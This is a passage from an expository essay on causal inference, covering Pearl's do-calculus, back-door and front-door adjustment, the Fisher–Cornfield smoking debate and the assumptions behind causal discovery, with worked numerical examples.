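Race is harder still, because people disagree about what changing it would mean. The change could be to skin colour, ancestry, neighbourhood, family income or other people's attitudes. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, think it would be strange to deny that race or sex can be a cause, but they urge care with claims such as that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of some disease if they had been Afro-Caribbean.

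One response is to study something easier to change. As *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports, VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers study interventions on factors such as education and income, through which racial classification affects people's lives. This is useful for policy because it shows how far a racial gap would shrink if, for example, incomes were equal, but it doesn't show what effect race itself has.

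Another response is to study perceived race. Researchers send employers identical job applications under names that suggest different races. Suppose that 100 in 1,000 applications get a reply under one name and 70 in 1,000 under the other. The names made a difference, but *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) points out that a name can change other impressions too. In its example, a prosecutor who reads a name on a file may draw conclusions about the defendant's neighbourhood and criminal record as well as their race. The gap of 30 replies is then an effect of everything the name suggests.

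*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a deeper disagreement between the philosopher Naftali Weinberger and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race, a separate variable that race affects, so changing the name tests one way race has effects. Kohler-Hausmann worries that things like names partly make up race as a social category. If so, names are related to race as LDL is to total cholesterol, and we can't assume that changing one leaves the meaning of the other intact. The job applications show discrimination on either view, but the two scholars disagree about whether to add an arrow from race to names.

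### What is the use of an effect nobody can bring about?

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, sets aside ambiguous variables and asks what we gain from knowing the effect of a variable that nobody can set directly. Take the chain

I → X → Y

where I is something we can change, such as a diet, X is cholesterol and Y is lifespan. Suppose that each unit of I changes X by a, that each unit of X changes Y by b, and that I has no other route to Y. Each unit of I then changes Y by ab.

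If X has no effect on Y, then no intervention that works through X alone can change Y, however much it changes X. This includes interventions that nobody has invented yet. Pearl imagines a salesman offering a miracle drug that reduces obesity. If you know that obesity has no effect on anything you care about, you can send him away without asking how well the drug works.

One qualification is that the drug might have side effects you like that do not go through obesity. Another is that it matters whether b is the same for everyone. Suppose that losing weight adds two years to the lives of half the population and takes two years from the other half. The average effect is 0, but a drug that caused weight loss only in the first half would do a lot of good. In his formulas, Pearl excludes this possibility by assuming that whatever makes people respond to the drug is unrelated to how their lifespan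 responds to weight.

Pearl also says that b is an upper bound on the effect of I "after proper normalization". Those last words are important. If a diet lowers BMI by 10 units and each unit lost adds 0.1 years of life, the diet adds a whole year, which is ten times b. In general, ab can't be larger than b in size unless a is larger than 1 in size. (One way to ensure that it isn't is to scale I and X so that each has a variance of 1. If nothing confounds them, a is then their correlation, which can't be above 1 or below −1.)

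On his blog, Pearl compares a world in which each unit of obesity shortens life by 20 years with one in which it shortens life by 0.1 years. In the first he would urge a search for weight-loss treatments, and in the second he would call it a waste of money, since a treatment could add only about a month of life per unit lost. But people can lose many units, so we also need to know how much a treatment could reduce obesity.

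For models that aren't linear, Pearl gives a formula that provides a more natural limit:

E(Y | do(I)) = the sum over x of P(x | do(I)) × E(Y | do(x))

E(Y | do(I)) is the average of Y under the intervention. To calculate it, we take the average of Y at each value of X and weight it by how often the intervention produces that value. Suppose that life expectancy is 82 for people who aren't obese and 76 for people who are, and that obesity causes the whole difference. If 40% of people are obese, the average is 79.6. A diet that lowers that share to 30% raises the average to 80.2. No intervention that works only through obesity could raise it above 82, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest value being averaged.

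Knowing b also lets us use the results of one intervention to predict the effects of another. If a trial of one diet gives us b, we can predict how a second diet will affect lifespan once we know how it affects cholesterol. Pearl compares this to a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The program learns about the actions it tries, but it needs a causal model to predict the effects of actions it hasn't tried or can't take.

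Someone who thinks do(x) is meaningless for such variables could still use it as a step in a calculation. For example, the front-door formula is one way to work out how smoking affects cancer, and it uses do(tar) along the way, though nobody sets the tar in people's lungs. Pearl compares this to using imaginary numbers to prove facts about real numbers.

### Indirect tests

If nobody can set X, we can't check the effect of do(x) directly. Pearl proposes testing the model we used to calculate it. The model's diagram often implies that some variables should be unrelated once we take others into account, and we can check this in the data. Sometimes it also implies that two ways of adjusting for confounders should give the same answer. If they don't, something in the diagram is wrong.

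We can also test a claim about X by experimenting on other variables. Suppose that, according to our diagram, I affects Y only through X, though a hidden factor influences both I and Y. We can then estimate the effect of I on Y from observational data using the front-door formula, and measure the same effect by randomizing I. If the results disagree, we should stop trusting our estimate of X's effect on Y.

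*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a simpler proposal by Yanovski and colleagues, which is to randomly assign people to several programmes that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount in each, the weight loss is probably responsible. In Ann's case, each unit of BMI lost through the drug adds half a year to her life, and each unit lost through exercise adds three quarters of a year, but each unit lost through smoking takes away a year and a half. These numbers differ so much that at least some of the methods must affect her lifespan other than through weight loss.

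Pearl likens indirect tests to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The comparison slightly overstates the strength of indirect tests, because astronomers then saw the planet through a telescope, whereas nobody will observe an intervention that directly sets someone's weight. A model that passes its tests could still be wrong about X in a way that those tests don't detect, so the result is only as secure as its untested assumptions. The same is true of much observational research on variables that people can manipulate.

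### Real policies

Nancy Cartwright, who used the toaster example to challenge modularity, also objects that policymakers don't carry out ideal interventions. They want to know what will happen if they put a policy in place, and a real policy usually changes many things, some of them unexpected.

Pearl gives two replies. First, a model can handle a policy that changes several variables, provided that we describe those changes in the model. Second, we often want to know about the ideal intervention anyway. In his example, governments can't stop people smoking, but they can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers may learn from the results of changes in advertising, but they want to know how smoking itself affects cancer. That effect depends on human biology and should be much the same everywhere, while the effect of advertising depends on how easily people in a particular place are persuaded.

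Knowing the effect of smoking helps predict what a policy will do in a new place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoking adds 10 percentage points to a person's risk of lung cancer. In one country, a ban on advertising reduces the proportion of smokers from 30% to 20%, so the overall risk falls by 1 point. In another, the ban only reduces it from 30% to 28%, so the risk falls by 0.2 points. Someone who knew only the first country's result would make a bad prediction about the second, while someone who knew the effect of smoking would only need to find out how many people there would quit.

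Cartwright's objection still matters to policymakers. If some people who quit smoking take up another habit that causes cancer, the predicted drop in cancer will be too large. Pearl can add an arrow to his causal diagram for this, but only if somebody thinks of it. He also says that if smoking had no effect on cancer, we could "comfortably conclude" that higher cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer rates. That follows only if the taxes don't affect cancer in some other way, for example by leading people to drink less. Policymakers therefore need to know more than the effect of do(smoking), though that effect is often the most reusable part of a forecast.

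### Moving the moon

Nobody can change the moon's pull on the tides, partly because we lack the equipment, but also because any physical process that moved the moon might disturb the tides in some other way. For instance, a massive object that pulled the moon into a different orbit would also pull on the oceans. Woodward requires that an intervention on the moon's pull affect the tides only through that pull, so there may be no physically possible intervention on it with respect to the tides.

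The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to treat causes nobody can manipulate. In the first, which it calls a "setting" intervention, we perform Pearl's surgery without asking how anyone could bring the change about. The second requires an intervention to be possible in some sense, and we have to say which sense.

Woodward thinks an intervention need not be physically possible, as long as we can describe the change coherently and use a well-supported theory to work out what would follow. We can do this for the moon with Newton's theory. The force that raises the tides falls with the cube of the distance, so if the moon were twice as far away and nothing else were different, that force would be one eighth as strong.

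The two approaches disagree about some odd cases. Suppose that a variable called "animal" can take the values lizard, kitten and raven. We can write an equation that makes blood temperature depend on it, set the variable to "kitten" instead of "lizard", and get warm blood instead of cold. If setting is enough, being a kitten causes warm blood. But we have no idea what it would be to turn a particular lizard into a kitten, so on the stricter approach this isn't a causal claim. Holland and Rubin would prefer to talk about the genes and chemical processes that make an animal warm-blooded. (The choice also affects which relations in fundamental physics count as causal.)

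The stricter approach seems more useful to someone judging a claim, because we can set any variable in a model once we have an equation for it, and the result may tell us nothing about the world. It also sensibly asks us to say what a change would do, whether or not anyone can make that change. Nobody can move the moon, but we know what would happen to the tides if it were further away. A dietitian can change a patient's total cholesterol, but we can't say what that will do to the patient's heart until we know which kind of cholesterol will change.

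## How to get an effect from observational data once a diagram is assumed

Researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so for many questions they have only records of what people chose to do. These records, combined with an assumed causal diagram, are sometimes enough to calculate P(y | do(x)). When they are, the effect is called identifiable.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, calls an effect identifiable if we can compute it uniquely from any positive distribution of the measured variables that is compatible with the diagram. "Positive" means that every combination of values sometimes occurs. If doctors treated every severely ill patient, for example, we would have no records of how such patients do without treatment. "Uniquely" means that any two models with this diagram that produce the same distribution of the measured variables must also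 give the same effect. Finding two such models that give different effects proves that the effect is not identifiable.

The definition assumes unlimited data. In practice we also have to estimate the probabilities from a sample. Pearl regards that as a separate task for ordinary statistics once we have a formula with no "do" in it.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Suppose that half of all patients with some disease have a severe form of it. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. In a thousand patients, the records show:

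| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often overall than untreated ones, even though treatment is associated with a higher recovery rate among both the severely ill and the less severely ill. This happens because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with.

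Let X be treatment, Y recovery and Z severity, and suppose that severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery. If we treated everybody, half of the treated patients would be severe cases, not 80%. So we take the recovery rate at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all patients:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70 with treatment and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60 without it, so treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The misleading figure of 0.58 comes from weighting the same treated recovery rates by 0.8 and 0.2 instead of equally, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

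Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for which variables we can use in this formula. A path is any sequence of arrows that joins X to Y, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z passes the test if:

- X doesn't affect any variable in Z, directly or indirectly;
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X (a "back door").

Here the only back-door path is treatment ← severity → recovery. Holding severity fixed blocks it. Holding a variable fixed generally blocks a path if the variable is a common cause or a step in a chain on that path.

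A path on which two arrows meet head to head is already blocked, and we open it if we hold fixed the variable where they meet, or anything that variable affects. *Causation, mediation and explanation* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2016) gives the example of smoking and salt, which both raise blood pressure. Suppose, for simplicity, that either one is enough to cause high blood pressure and that nothing else causes it. Then every nonsmoker with high blood pressure eats a lot of salt, while smokers with high blood pressure may or may not. Smoking and salt are therefore associated among people with high blood pressure, even if they are unrelated in the population as a whole. So it isn't safe to adjust for everything we can measure.

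### The same table with one arrow reversed

The 10-point benefit depends on the diagram having no arrow from treatment to Z and no unmeasured factor with arrows to both treatment and recovery.

Suppose we keep every number in the table but let Z be an infection that patients catch in hospital after treatment starts. The arrow now runs from treatment to Z, and treatment raises the infection rate from 20% to 80%. If nothing confounds treatment and recovery, the total effect of treatment is the difference between the recovery rates, 0.58 with treatment and 0.72 without. Treatment lowers the recovery rate by 14 percentage points, and adjusting for the infection would hide this harm.

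Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when we divide the data, also happens in real data. In *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?*, Michael Nielsen gives the example of the vote on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In the House of Representatives, 80% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats voted for it. But Democrats supported it at a higher rate in both regions, by 94% to 85% among northerners and 7% to 0% among southerners. (Only 10 of the 104 southerners were Republicans.) We can't tell from the percentages alone whether to compare the parties as a whole or within each region, because that depends on the arrows in the diagram, as the hospital example shows.

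### When nobody can measure the confounder

Suppose that a gene nobody can measure makes people want to smoke and also gives them lung cancer. The back-door path smoking ← gene → cancer is open, and we have no measured variable that blocks it.

In his 1996 lecture, Pearl imagines the tobacco industry and its critics agreeing on a diagram in which smoking may cause cancer and a gene may cause both. They ask a statistician to work out how strong each link is. The statistician says it's impossible, because the gene alone or smoking alone could explain any data on smoking and cancer. Somebody then suggests also measuring the tar in people's lungs. With those measurements, and under certain assumptions, the statistician can compute the effect of smoking on cancer.

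Write X for smoking, M for tar and Y for cancer. The arrows run from smoking to tar, from tar to cancer, and from the gene to both smoking and cancer. Here are invented records for a thousand people, half of them smokers:

| | People | Cancers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsmokers without tar | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Nonsmokers with tar | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Smokers without tar | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Smokers with tar | 400 | 240 | 60% |

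Cancer occurs in 56% of smokers and 14% of nonsmokers, a difference of 0.42. To find out how much of this is the effect of smoking, we work along the chain:

1. *Smoking to tar.* Nothing in the diagram confounds these two, so we can read the effect from the records. Smoking raises the probability of tar from 0.2 to 0.8.
2. *Tar to cancer.* There is a back-door path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, but we can block it by adjusting for smoking. With tar, the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. Without tar, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25.
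3. *Both together.* If everybody smoked, 80% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.41. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.29.

The effect of smoking is therefore 0.12, less than a third of the association. The general rule is the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over m of P(m | x) × [the sum over x′ of P(y | x′, m) × P(x′)]

The inner sum is the effect of tar. Nobody can set a person's tar directly, but this effect is only a step in the calculation. The x′ runs over both smokers and nonsmokers because we are averaging over how people actually smoke, not over the smoking we impose on them.

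The remaining 0.30 of the association is the gap between smokers and nonsmokers with the same amount of tar. In this diagram smoking can affect cancer only through tar, so the gap has to come from the gene.

The formula can reverse the apparent effect. Nielsen works through an example from Pearl with deliberately unrealistic figures, in which about 85% of smokers and about 10% of nonsmokers get cancer. But among both smokers and nonsmokers, people with tar get slightly less cancer than people without it. The formula then implies that smoking lowers the probability of cancer from 49.75% to 45.25%.

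### The missing arrows behind the 0.12

The result depends on the absence of all of these:

- an arrow from smoking straight to cancer, or through anything other than tar;
- an arrow from the gene to tar;
- any other hidden factor that influences both smoking and tar;
- any other hidden factor that influences both tar and cancer, such as dust at work that blackens the lungs and also causes tumours;
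- an arrow running backwards, for example from early cancer to smoking.

We can easily build models that break one of the first two assumptions and fit the records just as well. For simplicity, we suppose that in any model with a gene, everyone who has the gene smokes and nobody else does.

| What produces the records | Effect of smoking on cancer |
|---|---|
| Smoking deposits tar. Tar and the gene both cause cancer. | 0.12 |
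| There is no gene. Smoking causes cancer through tar and also directly. | 0.42 |
| The gene causes smoking, tar and cancer. Tar also causes cancer, but smoking does nothing. | 0 |

All three models imply exactly the same thousand records, so a larger sample wouldn't help us choose between them. If we use the front-door formula when there is a direct arrow from smoking to cancer, we attribute most of the harm from cigarettes to a gene that doesn't exist.

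Pearl describes the real content of a diagram as its "negative causal assertions", the claims we make by leaving arrows out. He shows that, unless we also assume something about the form of the equations, adding an arrow can make an effect impossible to identify but can never make it identifiable. A cautious researcher who draws every arrow that might exist will therefore often be unable to identify the effect.

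### What the do-calculus is for

The back-door and front-door formulas cover two common patterns. For other patterns, we can use the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl published in the 1990s. The aim is to rewrite an expression that contains "do" until only ordinary probabilities remain. One rule lets us drop an observation that makes no difference, another lets us replace an action with an observation, and the last lets us drop an action that makes no difference. Each rule applies only when the diagram passes a specific test.

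We can derive the front-door formula as follows. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so we may replace P(m | do(x)) with P(m | x). Once we set the tar, smoking has no other route to cancer, so we may drop do(x) and keep do(m). Setting tar doesn't change who smokes, so the weights are P(x′). Once we know whether someone smokes, no back-door path between tar and cancer remains open, so we may replace do(m) with m.

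Pearl's opening example in the 1995 paper shows why a general method is useful. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms and increase their oat crop, but they insist on choosing which plots to treat themselves. Their choice depends on last year's eelworm population, which nobody counted. Birds that eat eelworms complicate the problem further. Pearl concludes from his diagram that we can still calculate the fumigant's total effect on the crop if we count the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. We couldn't calculate it if some unmeasured factor affected both the end-of-season count and the crop.

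In 1995 Pearl didn't know whether his three rules were enough to find every identifiable effect. He and Ilya Shpitser showed in 2006 that they are. An algorithm can now find the formula for an effect if there is one, and otherwise returns failure. After a failure, the effect can be identified only by assuming more or measuring something else.

### How the smoking dispute was really argued

The front-door formula didn't exist when scientists were debating whether smoking causes lung cancer. Pearl doesn't think it would have settled the debate, because the two sides might not have agreed that smoking acts only through tar.

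The gene hypothesis came from Ronald Fisher, who had invented the randomized experiment. In letters to the *British Medical Journal* in 1957, reprinted in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959), he complained that researchers had not excluded two other explanations. Early cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke, or a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer. He added that heavy smokers get more cancer than light smokers, and people who quit get less, but that these facts did not independently confirm that smoking causes cancer, because whatever explained the main association might also explain them.

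Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, also looked for evidence by comparing the smoking habits of male twins in Germany. Habits were distinctly different in 24% of 51 identical pairs and 51% of 31 non-identical pairs. A critic in *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher replied with a second set of twins, most of them female. Only 4 of the 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth differed in their smoking, a similar proportion to the 5 of 26 pairs who grew up together.

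This is respectable evidence for an arrow from genes to smoking. But Fisher also needed an arrow from the *same* genes to lung cancer, and he had only analogies for that one, such as strains of mice that get different cancers and a blood group associated with stomach cancer. He also didn't say how strong the two arrows would have to be.

Jerome Cornfield worked that out. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959, argued that smokers' extra risk was too large for an explanation like Fisher's. Suppose that smoking does nothing. Let people with the gene have a cancer risk of a and people without it a lower risk of b. Let s be the proportion of smokers who have the gene, and n the proportion of nonsmokers. If smokers get cancer R times as often as nonsmokers, then

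sa + (1 − s)b = R × [na + (1 − n)b]

which we can rearrange as

(s − Rn)(a − b) = (R − 1)b

R is greater than 1, so the right-hand side can't be negative. Since a is greater than b, s − Rn can't be negative either. So the gene must be at least R times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least R, because even if every smoker had the gene and no nonsmoker did, the ratio of their risks would only be a/b.

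Cornfield's figure for R was nine. If 5% of nonsmokers had the gene, at least 45% of smokers would need it. The share would be 87% if the gene multiplied the risk of cancer by 20. If 12% of nonsmokers had the gene, Fisher's explanation would be impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would need it.

The US Surgeon General's 1964 report found a similar ratio. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, smokers in seven studies that followed people over time died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as nonsmokers. The ratio in individual studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

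Cornfield's argument calculates how strong a confounder the hidden gene would have to be to explain the observed association. It doesn't identify the effect of smoking, because the gene stays in the diagram. Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, describe this as a way to assess whether a binary unmeasured confounder could explain away an observed relative risk, and ask the same question about risk differences. Such a gene could still exist, as the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke says in a passage quoted by Milo Schield, who has collected writings on Cornfield. A large ratio makes it hard to think of a plausible confounder, but doesn't prove that there is none. Still, it was no longer enough for a sceptic to say "perhaps it's genetic", and according to Schield, Fisher never replied to the argument.

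Critics also pointed out that lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, too fast for genetic change to explain. Fisher agreed that genes couldn't explain the rise, but denied that the rise and the difference in cancer rates between smokers and nonsmokers had to have the same cause. He said smoking couldn't explain the rise either, since lung cancer had increased faster in men while smoking had increased more in women.

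Fisher is right about the logic, but he then needs separate causes for the rise and the difference, when smoking might account for both. His point about women is weak, because he described the supposed cancers as developing "after a long interval", so women who had recently taken up smoking would not yet have been ill. Burch's better objection, in *The Biology of Cancer* (1977), was that the recorded rates rose in men and women at nearly the same time, though women took up cigarettes some 30 years later. Better diagnosis could explain some of that, since it would raise the recorded rates for both sexes at once. Pearce and Vandenbroucke think the rise effectively refuted Fisher.

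Geneticists have since found variants that influence smoking and are associated with lung cancer. VanderWeele and others concluded that Fisher was "partially right", because the variants seemed to affect cancer other than through the number of cigarettes people smoked per day. Pearce and Vandenbroucke suggest instead that cigarettes per day is a poor measure of how much smoke people take in, so some of the effect of smoking looks like a direct effect of the gene. The variants don't raise the risk of lung cancer in people who have never smoked. Fisher's gene would have to raise their risk too, because on his theory smoking makes no difference.

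### Effect and mechanism

If we have identified an effect and the diagram is right, we know that Y responds to X, and by how much, but not what happens in between. In the hospital example, treatment raises the recovery rate from 60% to 70%. The calculation would be the same whether the drug killed a microbe, strengthened the immune system, or helped patients recover because they expected to.

The front-door formula traces the effect of smoking on cancer through tar because we assumed that route when we drew the diagram. Nielsen points out that tar might be a harmless by-product while smoke causes cancer in some other way, and that the statistics might be the same in both cases. He adds that an effect found in one population may not hold in another. Knowing the mechanism would help us judge whether it does.

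Finding the route by which a cause produces its effect takes further assumptions. Pearce and Vandenbroucke describe a traditional method of adjusting for a suspected intermediate step and seeing how much of the association is left. If smokers have twice the rate of heart disease, and 1.5 times the rate after adjusting for blood pressure, researchers might say that about half of the effect goes through blood pressure. But salt also raises blood pressure, and if it harms the heart in other ways too, adjusting for blood pressure opens a path from smoking through salt to heart disease. The division into halves can then be wrong even if the original figure of two is correct. Laboratory work on the mechanism can provide separate evidence of the route, and Pearce and Vandenbroucke note that it also strengthens the case that the association is causal.

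Knowing that smoking causes cancer is enough to justify advising people not to smoke. Cornfield and colleagues wrote in 1959 that more research was necessary but that the available information already justified public health measures.

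## Whether data alone can show which way causes run

The effect of smoking came out at 0.12, 0.42 or 0 depending on which diagram we assumed, and all three diagrams fitted the same records. With only two variables, researchers can't use data to settle which diagram is right unless they assume something about the form of the equations. They sometimes can with three or more, but only under general assumptions about how causes show up in data, and people can disagree about those too.

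### Two variables

Suppose that X is a measure of students' self-confidence and Y is their exam mark. Both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), we have rescaled both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Here are two models that fit:

- Confidence improves marks: Y = 0.5X + noise.
- Good marks improve confidence: X = 0.5Y + noise.

In each model the noise is Gaussian, has variance 0.75 and is independent of the cause. Two jointly Gaussian variables are fully described by their means, variances and correlation, which are the same in each model. The models therefore imply the same distribution of records, and measuring more students cannot distinguish them. But suppose a training course sets everyone's confidence to 2. The average mark rises to 1 if confidence improves marks, but stays at 0 if marks improve confidence. It also stays at 0 if neither affects the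 other and a supportive family raises both, an explanation that fits the records equally well.

The same is true of non-Gaussian variables. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables can be produced by a model with independent noise in which X causes Y, and also by one in which Y causes X.

Measuring a third variable doesn't automatically help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these two systems:

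| | Equation for Y | Equation for Z |
|---|---|---|
| Y affects Z | Y = aX + U | Z = bX + cY + V |
| Y doesn't affect Z | Y = aX + U | Z = dX + W |

If d = b + ac and W = cU + V, substituting the top system's equation for Y into its equation for Z gives the bottom system, so the two are observationally equivalent. Setting a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 gives the equations Z = X + 3Y and Z = 7X from the earlier example, with background factors added. Only the top system implies that intervening on Y would change Z.

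In the bottom system, the background factors U and W are correlated because W contains U. (If U and V are unrelated, the covariance of U and W is c times the variance of U.) The system therefore has an unmeasured confounder of Y and Z. If we assume that there are no such confounders, we can reject this system, because without the confounder Y and Z would be unrelated among cases with the same X, whereas in the records they would be related. Even then, we wouldn't know whether Y affects Z or Z affects Y. When an arrow joins every pair of three variables, the correlations fit all six possible causal orders.

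### What a missing association can reveal

We can learn more when some of the variables are unrelated. For example, smoking and eating salt both raise blood pressure. They may be unrelated in the population as a whole but associated among people with high blood pressure. A variable like blood pressure, with two arrows pointing into it, is called a collider.

The other ways of joining three variables in a line give the opposite pattern. (Here, holding Z fixed means looking only at records with the same value of Z.)

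| Diagram | X and Y in all records | X and Y with Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | associated | independent |
| X ← Z ← Y | associated | independent |
| X ← Z → Y | associated | independent |
| X → Z ← Y | independent | associated |

If X and Y are independent until we hold Z fixed, we can therefore reject the first three diagrams. If they are dependent until we hold Z fixed, we can reject only the last one.

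An example from Bareinboim and colleagues works like a whispering game. Anna whispers "yes" or "no" to Ben with equal probability, Ben passes it on to Clara, and each listener mishears one time in ten. Records of what all three said would look the same if the message had started with Clara and ended with Anna. Suppose we make Anna say "yes". If the message starts with Anna, Clara says "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the message starts with Clara, the probability that she says "yes" is still 0.5.

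Two diagrams imply the same independences if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Such diagrams are called "Markov equivalent". A line of 50 variables with no colliders can be drawn as 50 equivalent diagrams, because any variable could be the source, with arrows running outwards from it.

Pearl's *Causality* turns this into a procedure:

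1. Join each pair of variables, unless holding some set of other variables fixed makes them independent.
2. Look for variables A and B that are both joined to C but not to each other. If making A and B independent didn't require holding C fixed, draw arrows from A and B into C.
3. Add any other arrowheads that we need to avoid creating a new collider or a loop.

We can try this on the earlier lawn example, where the true arrows run from the season to rain and the sprinkler, from both to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. Rain and the sprinkler are independent once we hold the season fixed, but become associated if we hold wetness fixed as well. So wetness is a collider, with arrows running into it from rain and the sprinkler. Rain and slipperiness are independent once we hold wetness fixed, so wetness isn't a collider between those two, and the remaining arrow must run from wetness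 to slipperiness.

That gives the direction of three of the five arrows from observational records alone. The procedure can't determine the direction of the other two. One diagram that still fits the data has rain causing the season, which then affects the sprinkler. Nobody believes this, but ruling it out takes knowledge that isn't in the data.

### What the procedure assumes

The procedure relies on the *causal Markov condition*, which says that a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once we hold its direct causes fixed. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that this is true by construction in any structural causal model with independent background factors and no loops. We still have to assume that such a model describes the variables we measured. That assumption would fail if we forgot to record the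 season, because rain and the sprinkler would be associated although neither affects the other.

The Markov condition alone rules out too few diagrams. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables satisfies it whatever the data look like, because it implies no independences. Pearl therefore adds *minimality*, a version of Occam's razor. He prefers one diagram to another if the other could produce every distribution that the first could, and others as well. He infers that X causes Y only if a chain of arrows runs from X to Y in every minimal diagram that fits the data.

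His last assumption, *faithfulness*, which he calls stability, is that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the diagram and would survive small changes in the strengths of the arrows. Influences that exactly cancel, like the two effects of the blood-pressure pill, violate it. Pearl compares the assumption to how we interpret a picture of a chair. We believe it shows one chair, not two with one exactly hiding the other, because the slightest change of viewpoint would reveal a second chair.

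When faithfulness fails, the procedure can give an answer that is confidently wrong. In an example from Kugler and colleagues, A affects both B and C, and B affects C:

B = A + noise
C = 2A − B + noise

If A and both noise terms have variance 1, B and C are uncorrelated but become correlated once we hold A fixed. A method that uses only correlations will therefore classify A as a collider and draw arrows from B and C into A, both pointing the wrong way.

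The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. Its probability would be zero if we picked the strengths of the arrows at random from a continuous range, and this is a theorem for linear Gaussian models. This defence is weaker than it sounds because a limited sample can't distinguish a correlation of exactly zero from a very small one. Kugler and colleagues cite work showing that near-cancellations are surprisingly common in such models and quickly become more common as we add variables and arrows. They also cite a proof that, under faithfulness alone, no sample size is large enough to make a method reliable for every model. Cancellation also isn't a coincidence when something maintains the balance, as a thermostat does.

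### Hidden causes

An unmeasured factor that affects two variables can make them correlated even if neither affects the other. In the lawn example, the collider shows that wetness doesn't affect rain, but not that rain affects wetness, since something unmeasured might affect both.

The arrow from wetness to slipperiness is safer. If a hidden factor affected both, holding wetness fixed would open a path from rain, through wetness and the hidden factor, to slipperiness. Rain and slipperiness would then be associated among days with equally wet grass, but they aren't. And if wetness had no effect on slipperiness, rain wouldn't be associated with slipperiness. Rain works like an intervention in an experiment here, because it changes how wet the grass is and affects slipperiness only through wetness.

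If we add the outside knowledge that rain doesn't change the season, we can use the season in the same way to establish the arrow from rain to wetness. This seems to me the most attractive use of these methods, because a little undisputed knowledge combined with data can establish an arrow that neither would establish alone.

### Assuming something about the noise

Another approach is to restrict the form of the equations, which can reveal the direction even with two variables. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y equals X plus 1 if a coin lands heads and X otherwise. Whatever the roll, the coin adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the noise is independent of X. But the uncertainty about X depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 1, X must be 1. So we can't write X as a function of Y plus independent noise. If we assume that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent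 noise, X must be the cause.

This fails for the students' confidence and marks, because a linear Gaussian model fits equally well in both directions. Qiao and colleagues trained a neural network to tell cause from effect in simulated pairs. When the relationship was linear and the noise Gaussian, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. When they made the relationship slightly curved, it was right at least 97% of the time.

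It is unclear how we would know that real noise is like this. Kugler and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed way to decide which assumptions of this kind are reasonable. Some are popular mostly by convention, while researchers dismiss others as tricks even though they work just as well. For example, in many simulations variables further down the causal order have larger variances, so sorting them by variance is a good way to find the order. Most researchers treat this pattern as a flaw in the simulations, though there is some evidence that it also occurs in real data.

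### "No causes in, no causes out"

Nancy Cartwright's slogan is that we can't draw causal conclusions from data without causal assumptions. In *Causality*, Pearl offers a rival slogan, "Occam's razor in, some causes out", meaning that a preference for simpler models lets us infer some causal relationships from data. Elsewhere he cites Cartwright's slogan with approval.

These positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of assumption. Pearl is right that we needn't start with any particular arrow, since the procedure found that wet grass becomes slippery without any information about lawns. But it relies on the Markov condition and faithfulness, which are very general claims about how causes relate to probabilities, so Cartwright is right that it needs causal assumptions. Calling them "Occam's razor" understates them, because a preference for simple diagrams helps us find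 the truth only if causal links usually show up as statistical dependence.

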